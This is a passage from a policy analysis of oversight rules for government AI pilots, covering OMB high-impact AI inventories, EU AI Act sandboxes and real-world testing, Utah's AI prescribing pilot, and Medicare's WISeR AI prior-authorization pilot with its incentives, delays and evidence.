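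| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Energy | Relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses, which included versions of Microsoft Copilot, as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact, while its one deployed high-impact use still fell short |
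| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, though its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished |
| State | Retired a high-impact use that it had earlier listed as a pilot, and gave no information about appeals for two others |

Some of these decisions look sensible. An office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, and OMB asked agencies to retire systems that fail the checks. Veterans Affairs withdrew four systems, which suggests that a firm deadline can act as a stop rule. Relabelling is harder to judge from outside because it removes the duty to follow the practices without changing the system or how staff use it.

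Agencies rarely used waivers. The Energy Department reported that its chief AI officer had waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the department did not class the tool as high-impact. The incomplete entries make it unlikely that waivers were rare because nearly every agency had complied. An agency that can relabel a system or call it a pilot has little reason to seek a waiver, which requires a public justification.

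The agencies could not reasonably claim surprise. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that many of the practices came from the Biden administration's rules of March 2024, which gave agencies two years to prepare.

### Mobile Fortify, an app for scanning faces

The Department of Homeland Security was one of five departments that neither responded to FedScoop nor published an updated inventory. Its high-impact systems include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use during operations to photograph a person's face and confirm their identity against a database. A false match could lead an agent to detain the wrong person. The department had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings did not accept that as an excuse because officials had known the deadline for a year.

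FedScoop described the app as deployed rather than as a pilot, so the department should have had all seven practices in place by 3 April or stopped using it. FedScoop described it as still in use after the deadline, and without an updated inventory the public could not check whether the department had complied. OMB can ask for evidence, but its memorandum sets no penalty for an agency that misses the deadline and keeps using the AI.

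Had the department introduced the app as a pilot, it would have owed the public even less. It could have described a trial in one region for one year as limited. Someone an agent has stopped in the street can hardly opt out of a scan, so the department probably would not have had to offer an opt-out, which is required only "when possible". An immediate appeal would also have been hard to arrange. It would clearly have been practicable to measure the app's accuracy on volunteers first, as police in Berlin did with their cameras, but the department's own chief AI officer would have decided whether to require it.

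### Human review when there are not enough people

Human review is one of the seven practices in these rules, and it also helps an agency argue that its AI is not the principal basis for a decision. OMB warns that a system can be high-impact even with a human involved, yet agencies argued that AI was not the principal basis for decisions in the case of many of the 32 systems that lost their higher-risk label.

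Some agencies may no longer have the staff to keep a person involved in every AI task. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference on 21 October 2026 that the government would struggle to do this because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, but with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and a strong system for managing risk. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop.

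Rojas works on computer systems and security, where an unsupervised tool usually threatens individual rights less than one that assesses benefit claims. The shortage of staff affects the oversight of both. If officials have no time to question a recommendation, the AI becomes the principal basis for the decision, however the agency classifies it in its inventory. An agency that cuts its reviewers should therefore reconsider which of its systems are high-impact. In a pilot, an agency could cite the same shortage as a reason to find that human oversight is not practicable.

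### How an EU sandbox works

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that filter job applicants or help police identify suspects. The organisation that develops a system, called the provider, must normally show that the system complies before anyone uses it. A ministry that builds its own software can be a provider.

Article 57 of the EU AI Act lets providers develop and test such systems in a regulatory sandbox first:

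1. The provider and the supervising authority agree on a plan for a limited time. If the project includes tests on real people, the plan has to cover them.
2. The authority gives advice, supervises the work and looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the system uses personal data, the data protection authority takes part.
3. If a significant risk appears, the provider must reduce it. The authority can suspend the test for a time or permanently if nothing effective can be done.
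4. At the end, the authority writes a report on the results and lessons, which the provider can use later as evidence of compliance.

The main protection is that authorities may not fine a participant for breaking the AI Act if it keeps to the plan, meets the conditions of entry and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws if the bodies that enforce them helped to supervise the test and gave guidance. Participants remain liable for any damage they cause to other people.

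This is closer to the arrangement in American aviation than to OMB's exemption for AI pilot projects. The rules stay in force, and the provider avoids a penalty by working openly with a body that can act on what it learns. A provider that reports a serious fault still risks having its test suspended. The authority has no fixed error rate at which it must intervene, and the Act requires it to use its discretion with the aim of supporting innovation.

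Relief from fines may matter very little to a government pilot, because Article 99 of the EU AI Act lets each country decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies. A ministry that cannot be fined gains mainly the regulator's advice, although NAV's experience in Norway suggests that advice can be valuable without any relief.

Article 59 is more useful to public bodies because it allows a sandbox project to reuse personal data collected for another purpose, if the system serves an important public interest and anonymous or synthetic data would not do. NAV faced a similar problem when it wanted to train its model on the records of people who were no longer on sick leave. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) notes that the processing may not lead to decisions affecting the people whose data is used. Developers can therefore learn from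 old records without exposing those people to an untested system.

The Act is weaker on disclosure. Authorities must publish their annual sandbox reports, which cover incidents and lessons learned, or at least abstracts of them. But the report on an individual project becomes public only if both the provider and the authority agree. A ministry could therefore withhold the details of a failed test.

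### Testing on the public outside a sandbox

A provider can also test a high-risk system on real people without joining a sandbox. Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, it must send a plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices AI products. The plan sets out the test's aims, methods and duration, the people and places it covers, and how the provider will monitor it. The test can last up to six months, and the provider can extend it once by another six after notifying the authority. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

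If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires explicit permission. This protects providers from slow officials, but an understaffed authority could approve a risky test by not reading the plan in time.

Under Article 61 of the EU AI Act, people must freely consent to take part in a real-world test after the provider has explained the test and any inconvenience it may cause. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the provision in *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*.

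Police are the main exception. Article 60 lets a law enforcement body run a test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that neither the test nor its results harm the people involved and that the body deletes their data afterwards. A police force could therefore run face-matching software on a crowd to count the software's errors, if the rest of the Act allowed that use, but it could not stop and arrest people because of the matches, as the Metropolitan Police did in its London trials.

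The public is unlikely to hear of such a test beforehand. Providers register tests for policing, migration and border control in a secure, non-public part of the EU's database. Under Article 71, only the authorities can see most other test entries unless the provider agrees to publish them. Secrecy matters less when a test cannot affect anyone, but outsiders would probably not notice if a police force broke that condition.

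The Act also has a penalty default, the unattractive fallback that experimentalists recommend. A test does not count as putting a system into service as long as the provider meets all the conditions. If the provider breaks one, it faces the ordinary duties for a high-risk system. OMB's exemption also depends on conditions, but the agency running the pilot judges whether it has met them, while in the EU a separate authority does. Neither set of rules caps the number of people in a test, though the European authority can see the planned number and refuse the test.

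### Sandboxes postponed to August 2027

Each EU country originally had to open at least one national sandbox by August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, changed several parts of the AI Act because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. It moved the sandbox deadline to 2 August 2027. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into products on 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

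If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, participants will have four months before the first of those duties applies. Until then, relief from fines for breaking them has little practical effect. There is also no record yet of what happens when a government system goes wrong in one of these sandboxes.

The evidence from older sandboxes, mostly in finance, is limited. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) lists benefits for regulators, companies and consumers, but cites a World Bank warning that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh them. Ahern (2025) notes in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that there is little empirical research on whether sandboxes work. Studies have linked sandboxes to more investment in financial start-ups, which is a sign of investors' confidence but doesn't show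 whether regulators found faults sooner.

Ahern also worries that companies will look for the country with the most lenient sandbox, or stay away because the authority cannot relax the rules for them. Government agencies are less likely to look abroad, since a national ministry normally deals with its own country's authorities. But their sandbox might still be too lenient, because the same government pays for both the pilot and its supervisor.

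A review of ten years of financial sandboxes found limited evidence that benefits to the participating firms led to better regulation. Drawing on that review, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) argue in *MARLA* that supervisors need to set objectives beforehand, keep negative results, report evidence in comparable forms and have a way to turn findings into new guidance or rules. The AI Act's annual reports could meet some of these needs, but the right to keep a project's report private makes this harder, because other agencies most need to hear about the failures.

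### Utah's prescribing pilot and its stages

Neither OMB nor the EU says how closely humans should check the early cases in a pilot, or when they can safely check fewer. Utah has set numbers for this for a private medical service, which the state permitted and the company Nolla Health runs. In a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

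Doctors check less as the number of patients grows. The last column uses the rule of three to give the highest rate of serious errors consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence.

| Patients | What doctors do | Highest error rate after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Review decisions afterwards | 0.6% for all 500 |
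| After the 500th | Check a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

If doctors found no serious errors in 500 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean 600 serious errors in a service with 100,000 patients. If the doctors noticed only half of the serious errors, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%.

The two groups of patients also provide different evidence. During the first 100 cases, a doctor can block a bad prescription, so the useful figure is how often doctors change or refuse the AI's proposals. Only the next 400 patients can be harmed by a prescription that no doctor has approved. If none of them suffers serious harm, the upper limit on the rate of such harm is 0.75%.

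Those figures are tolerable for acne creams, because most mistakes should be mild and patients can see a doctor instead, but they would be much too weak for a drug that can kill or a system that stops people's benefits.

The weekly sample has to be large enough to catch a fault that appears later, for example after the company updates its model. Suppose the service grows to 1,000 prescriptions a week, 1% of them are wrong, and doctors check 20. The doctors would have an 18% chance of seeing an error each week, so they would take five and a half weeks on average to find the first one. By then about 55 patients would have received a wrong prescription. Checking 100 a week would raise the chance to 63% and cut the average wait to about a week and a half.

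Federal agencies could copy this design without any change to OMB's rules. A chief AI officer could certify a pilot for its first 100 cases, with staff approving every decision, and allow the next 400 only if the error rate stayed below a limit set in advance. Without such a limit, a pilot could reach 500 cases without anyone having to show that its error rate was acceptable.

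## The AI pilot for approving Medicare treatment, WISeR

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) uses AI to help decide whether Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, will pay for a treatment. It is a much larger medical pilot than Utah's, in which doctors check fewer of an AI system's acne prescriptions as the number of patients grows. WISeR began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington state, and is due to end on 31 December 2031.

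The pilot brings prior authorization, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it, into traditional Medicare. Private insurers routinely require this, including those that run Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. WISeR covers 13 kinds of treatment, such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators, some spinal surgery and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, chose one technology company for each state to review the requests.

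About 6.4 million people in the six states have traditional Medicare. In 2024, 207,500 of them received at least one of these treatments, according to an analysis of Medicare claims by KFF, a health research organisation (*Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, 2026).

The companies applied to join, but "the patients did not volunteer", as Greg Landsman, a Democratic congressman from Ohio, said in Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* (2026). Patients can avoid the pilot by switching to a Medicare Advantage plan, but virtually everyone in those plans needs prior authorization for something. The other option is to get treated in a state outside the pilot. In KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who already drove two and a half hours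 each way for his back injections, said he might go to Kansas instead.

### What section 1115A lifts

CMS runs WISeR through its Innovation Center, which tests new ways of paying for and delivering care under section 1115A of the Social Security Act. That section, which the Social Security Administration publishes as *Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation*, gives these tests several legal protections.

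| Check | What the section lifts | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Medicare rules that the health secretary needs to waive to run the test | Evidence that the model addresses poor care or avoidable spending |
| Disclosure | The Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs how agencies collect information from the public | Freedom of information law and a public evaluation |
| Spending | Any requirement that the model pay for itself at first | A later certificate from CMS's chief actuary |
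| Court review | Challenges to the choice of model, companies and places, and to the model's design, length, ending or expansion | Appeals over individual claims |

CMS planned to waive two sections of the Act that could limit its use of prior authorization. It did not waive any law against fraud or abuse.

Section 1115A limits court review more than section 1115, the older provision under which Medicaid recipients persuaded a judge to stop Arkansas's work requirement. A patient in Ohio can appeal when Medicare refuses to pay for a treatment but cannot challenge the decision to test WISeR there.

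In return, the section imposes something close to a stop rule. Once testing begins, the secretary must end or change a model unless the secretary expects it to improve care without raising spending, cut spending without harming care, or improve care and cut spending. The chief actuary must certify the expected effect on spending. But the section sets no deadline for this judgement and no threshold for harm to patients, and no court may review the result.

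The secretary must also evaluate every model, including its effects on patients, and publish the results "in a timely fashion". Expanding a model, for example to the whole country, requires a formal rule and three findings:

- The expansion should cut spending without reducing the quality of care, or improve care without raising spending.
- The chief actuary must certify that it would not increase net spending.
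- It must not deny or limit anyone's coverage or benefits.

CMS may be able to enlarge WISeR considerably without passing these tests. In its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), CMS told companies that it might add more firms, regions and treatments in later years. It gave the number of applicants and newly identified treatments as examples of what would guide these additions, but did not include the pilot's results so far. The current limits of six states and 13 treatments are therefore not a fixed cap.

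### From request to appeal

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The doctor's office sends the patient's records to the company, either directly or through the contractor that processes Medicare claims in that state.
2. The company uses its software and clinicians to compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage rules. The software may approve a request without human review.
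3. Before refusing a request, the company must have a clinician review it and confirm that it does not meet the rules.
4. The company normally sends its decision within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health. An approval lasts 120 days. The doctor also receives a tracking number to use when billing Medicare.
5. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who specialises in the condition.
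6. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway and bill Medicare. Medicare will refuse the claim, and the doctor or patient can then use the ordinary appeals process.

A formal appeal is therefore possible only after treatment, when someone already faces an unpaid bill. Patients who cannot take that risk, or whose doctors will not, cannot appeal, so the number of successful appeals will understate the number of wrong refusals. Complaints understated the number of false debts in Robodebt in the same way.

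When CMS (2025) announced the pilot, it presented prior authorization as optional. A doctor may treat the patient without requesting it and then send the bill. The company then asks for the medical records, which the doctor has 45 days to supply, and decides whether Medicare should pay. The doctor therefore risks not being paid for treatment already given.

The pilot also eases the checks on reliable doctors. A doctor who submits at least ten requests in an assessment period and has 90% of them approved can earn an exemption lasting at least a year. The first exemptions were due in July 2026.

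### What a company earns from a refusal

Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews. WISeR companies instead earn a share of what Medicare saves when it does not pay for a treatment. To calculate the payment for each refusal, CMS starts with the average amount Medicare recently paid for that treatment in the area, including related services on the same bill. It reduces that amount by the share of such claims that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary before the pilot. It then takes 25% of the remainder and adjusts the result for the company's quality score, which reflects accuracy and speed.

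payment = average cost × (1 − earlier refusal rate) × 25% × quality multiplier

If a treatment costs Medicare $1,000 and Medicare already refused 3% of claims for it, the saving that counts is $970, and a quarter of that is $242.50.

| What happens to the request | Company's payment |
|---|---|
| Approved | $0 |
| Refused, quality score of 85% or more | $242.50 |
| Refused, quality score from 60% to 84% | $230.38 |
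| Refused, quality score below 60% | $218.25 |
| Refused, then approved when the doctor resubmits within 120 days | $0 |
| Refused, but Medicare pays after an appeal | $0, and CMS takes back anything already paid |

The worst quality score costs the company only 10% of its payment. A company with 1,000 refusals like this one would lose $24,250, and could make up the loss with 112 more refusals that nobody reversed.

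CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes other features that discourage wrong refusals. The company earns at most one payment for a patient's treatment, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and it pays for every review itself. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot.

The cost of repeated reviews protects patients only if doctors resubmit refused requests. Suppose a second review costs the company $60. Compared with approving the request at once, the company gains $242.50 from a wrong refusal if the doctor gives up, and loses $60 if the doctor resubmits and wins. Leaving aside audits and quality scores, wrong refusals would be profitable on average if more than about a fifth of doctors gave up.

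This calculation shows the incentive the contract creates, not what any company has done. Paying a flat fee for each correct decision, whether approval or refusal, would remove that incentive. But CMS would then have to pay even if the reviews saved nothing, a risk the companies bear now.

### The first months

CMS launched WISeR about six months after announcing it. The most detailed account of the launch, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), summarises about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS. EFF campaigns against the pilot's secrecy, but the records come from CMS, its contractors and medical providers.

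About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company handling Ohio, warned CMS that its software would lack some functions and had not been fully tested. It blamed changing requirements and too little time to test with doctors. Because CMS would not postpone the launch, Innovaccer said it would approve every request until the software was ready. That protected patients from wrong refusals, but it meant that Ohio could not begin with a real test of AI screening. A status report in April showed that some features were still unfinished.

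CMS's public target was an answer within 72 hours. EFF found that companies missed this target for a significant number of requests in the first few months, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. In a March survey about Innovaccer, one provider described waiting more than six weeks for a tracking number while patients' operations were cancelled. Others described patients crying in pain. People with the worst experiences may have been more likely to respond, so the survey cannot show how common these delays were.

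Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more than it approved. That is a lot given that 207,500 people used these treatments across all six states in all of 2024, although one patient may need several treatments a year. A company may also refuse a request because of missing paperwork and approve it later. The totals do not show how many refusals were wrong or how many patients went without care.

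CMS noticed many of the problems quickly. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies.

| Company | Letter | CMS's complaint | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
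| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February | Online portal not working by the extended deadline of 5 February | No written reply released |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Said the problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews |
| Virtix Health, Washington | 17 March | Blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" | No written reply released |

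CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold the company's payments. EFF says Virtix had to submit such a plan, so the two accounts either conflict or describe separate demands. The letters are good evidence of administrative failure, but they do not show what happened to individual patients.

#### Waiting times in Washington state

Evidence about patients comes mainly from a Washington State Hospital Association survey of 16 hospitals, reported in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* from Senator Maria Cantwell's office. Hospitals said that procedures that used to take about two weeks to arrange now took four to eight weeks. The University of Washington's medical system waited 15 to 20 days on average for an answer and had almost 100 patients waiting for back injections.

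One patient in the report, Michael Edgerly, is a 78-year-old former mailman with severe back pain. Virtix refused his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. He offered to pay for it himself, but his provider would not let him while it contested the refusal. He could walk again after the injection.

Cantwell is a Democrat who opposes the pilot, and hospitals lose time and income because of it. The report's comparison is also partly unclear. It lists approval times of one and three days before WISeR, although traditional Medicare did not generally require approval for these treatments. Those figures also match the CMS targets given in the report. The figure of 15 to 20 days is more useful because it can be compared directly with the three-day target.

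#### Did the AI make mistakes?

Some doctors suspect it did. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that he had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the reviewer refused the operation because of numbness. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection for a patient and received a refusal that discussed the middle of the back. Jeremy Friese, who runs Humata Health, the pilot's contractor in Oklahoma, said he had not heard of any AI hallucinations.

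A tired clinician could have made either mistake, and outsiders have no error rates to settle the question. EFF's *FOIA Request* (2026), sent on 29 January, asked CMS for any tests of the companies' systems for accuracy, bias and hallucinations. EFF's list of what CMS has released includes contracts, the companies' applications, status reports and the actuary's estimates, but no such tests. CMS asked applicants to explain how they checked their software, so the applications may contain some of this information.

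### A fall in treatment that nobody can yet interpret

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal *JAMA*. They used Epic Cosmos, a large collection of electronic health records, to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country during 2024, 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (November 2026).

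The comparison separates the pilot's effect from national trends. Suppose doctors in the pilot states gave 1,000 injections a month before WISeR, and the number elsewhere then rose by 2%. Without the pilot, the expected number in the pilot states would be 1,020 a month. If doctors there gave only 867, that would be 15% fewer than expected.

The real fall in steroid injections for back pain was also 15%. Combined use of the other targeted treatments fell by nearly 20%. The gap was widest in the first three months and narrowed in the next three. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, found no significant change in the use of treatments outside the pilot, which makes it less likely that something else in those states caused the fall.

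According to Levin-Scherz, the data also covered patients outside Medicare. The effect on Medicare patients may therefore have been larger than the headline figures. If half of the injections went to people in traditional Medicare and nothing changed for the others, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall in the traditional Medicare group.

The study could not tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary, which Neprash called the key question. The fall could have several causes:

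- The companies may have correctly refused treatments that did not meet Medicare's rules.
- They may have wrongly refused treatments that did.
- Doctors may have stopped asking because of the paperwork, whether or not the patient needed treatment.
- Patients may have had the treatment later, which would fit the narrowing gap.

Barnett thought doctors might be adapting quickly and wondered whether the extra work would be worthwhile if it changed little about who received care.

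Independent clinicians could help separate these explanations by reviewing a random sample of refusals and approvals without knowing the company's decision, much as experts rechecked the applications that Amsterdam's model flagged. CMS already plans to audit decisions against its coverage rules, so publishing those results by company and treatment would answer part of the question. The agency also plans to monitor whether patients who are refused pain treatment have more operations, take more painkillers or visit emergency departments more often, which would help detect harm among people who never appeal.

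### The case for the pilot

Medicare pays for a lot of treatment that does little for patients. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, its official adviser, estimated that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on such low-value services in 2022. The commission has also flagged kyphoplasty, an operation on fractured vertebrae that WISeR covers, as overused, and unnecessary surgery exposes patients to complications.

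Skin substitutes are the most striking example. The health department's inspector general warned that Medicare's spending on them had risen nearly 700% in two years, raising "major concerns about fraud, waste, and abuse". KFF found that this spending grew from $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, when skin substitutes accounted for 83% of Medicare's spending on the treatments in the pilot.

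CMS also had evidence that prior authorization can work. It reported that after it began requiring approval for certain outpatient procedures, half-yearly spending on them fell by nearly a third, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. An evaluation of an earlier pilot, for regular non-emergency ambulance trips, found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths. AI might make the process less burdensome. Friese said that Humata's system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the medical records support approval, and that its computers cannot refuse a request.

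CMS chose mostly non-urgent treatments, kept Medicare's coverage rules unchanged and required a clinician to review every refusal. Abe Sutton, who directs the Innovation Center, told KFF Health News that the aim was to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care". CMS's letters to the companies also show that it exercised some oversight of them.

These are good reasons to test prior authorization, but some give limited support to this design. Spending on skin substitutes grew mainly because the price per service rose by 820% between 2019 and 2024, while use rose by 84%. Prior authorization does not change prices. CMS separately cut the price nationwide on the day WISeR began, and expects that cut to reduce spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90% in 2026. Of the people nationwide who received treatments now included in WISeR in 2024, only 9% received skin substitutes, while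 86% were treated for back, neck or joint pain. Most patients in the pilot therefore face delays over treatments on which spending had hardly grown.

Friese's 88% also leaves out the cases that matter most to critics. It describes requests that the records support, so it does not show how often the system fails to recognise a valid request, or how long the other 12% wait. Clinician review is a safeguard if the clinician reads the records independently, but a weaker one if a busy reviewer starts from the problems the software flagged. The reviewer's employer also earns money only from refusals. CMS could test whether the software's assessment influences reviewers by giving some of them the records without it and comparing their decisions.

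CMS may not keep the pilot limited to non-urgent treatments either. A June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF discusses adding urgent services in later years, including air ambulances and cancer treatment. In June 2026, Sutton said CMS was not then considering changes to the list.

### How the facts came out

Many of the most informative facts came from the pilot's own monitoring, but the public learned them only because of a lawsuit.

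| Fact | Who recorded it, and when | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Innovaccer had not fully tested its software | The company, about December 2025 | EFF's lawsuit, September 2026 |
| Companies missed the 72-hour target | Medicare's claims contractors, from January 2026 | EFF's lawsuit, September 2026 |
| Two companies refused over 20,000 requests | A status report, March 2026 | EFF's lawsuit, September 2026 |
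| CMS had challenged four companies | CMS, February and March 2026 | EFF's lawsuit, October 2026 |
| Patients in Washington state waited weeks | Hospitals, April 2026 | Cantwell's report, April 2026 |
| Doctors suspected AI errors | Doctors, spring 2026 | KFF Health News, June 2026 |
| Use of the treatments fell | University researchers, 2026 | *JAMA*, October 2026 |

CMS resisted earlier requests for information. Seventeen House Democrats wrote to the agency in August 2025 to ask how the pilot would work, and one of their offices said in January that it had never replied. EFF sued in March 2026 and told Courthouse News that CMS had missed two deadlines for answering its records request. Democrats were still asking for more data in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

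Part of this history supports the candour prediction. Innovaccer admitted before the launch that its software was not ready, and CMS confronted the companies within weeks. But CMS did not wait after Innovaccer's admission, and candour between the companies and CMS did not help doctors and patients, who could have planned for delays if they had known about them. Hospitals and patients noticed the delays themselves, but they could not see that similar failures had occurred in other states or that CMS already knew.

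The lawsuit could obtain documents but not change the pilot, because Section 1115A left freedom of information law in place but blocked most ways to challenge WISeR's design in court. Publishing each company's refusals, waiting times and reversals monthly would have given the public much of the same information at least five months earlier, without identifying any patient or stopping the test. CMS already collected such figures to monitor the companies.

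### The Senate vote and the December deadline

Congress can still stop the pilot. In May 2026 its auditors at the Government Accountability Office concluded that the document launching WISeR effectively transferred authority over some Medicare payment decisions to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress for review before it took effect.

In July, Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, tried to repeal WISeR through a resolution. The Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines against taking it up, according to Hanson and to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026). Republicans were less united in the House. The Republican-led Appropriations Committee there approved a ban on funding the pilot in September 2025 and again in June 2026. The first ban was left out of the final spending law, and the bill containing the second stalled.

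As of early December 2026, WISeR is still running under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December. Its opponents could try to add the ban to the next spending bill, and Democrats take control of both houses on 3 January. Congress may therefore decide the pilot's future before CMS publishes any finding on whether the patients who went without treatment needed it.
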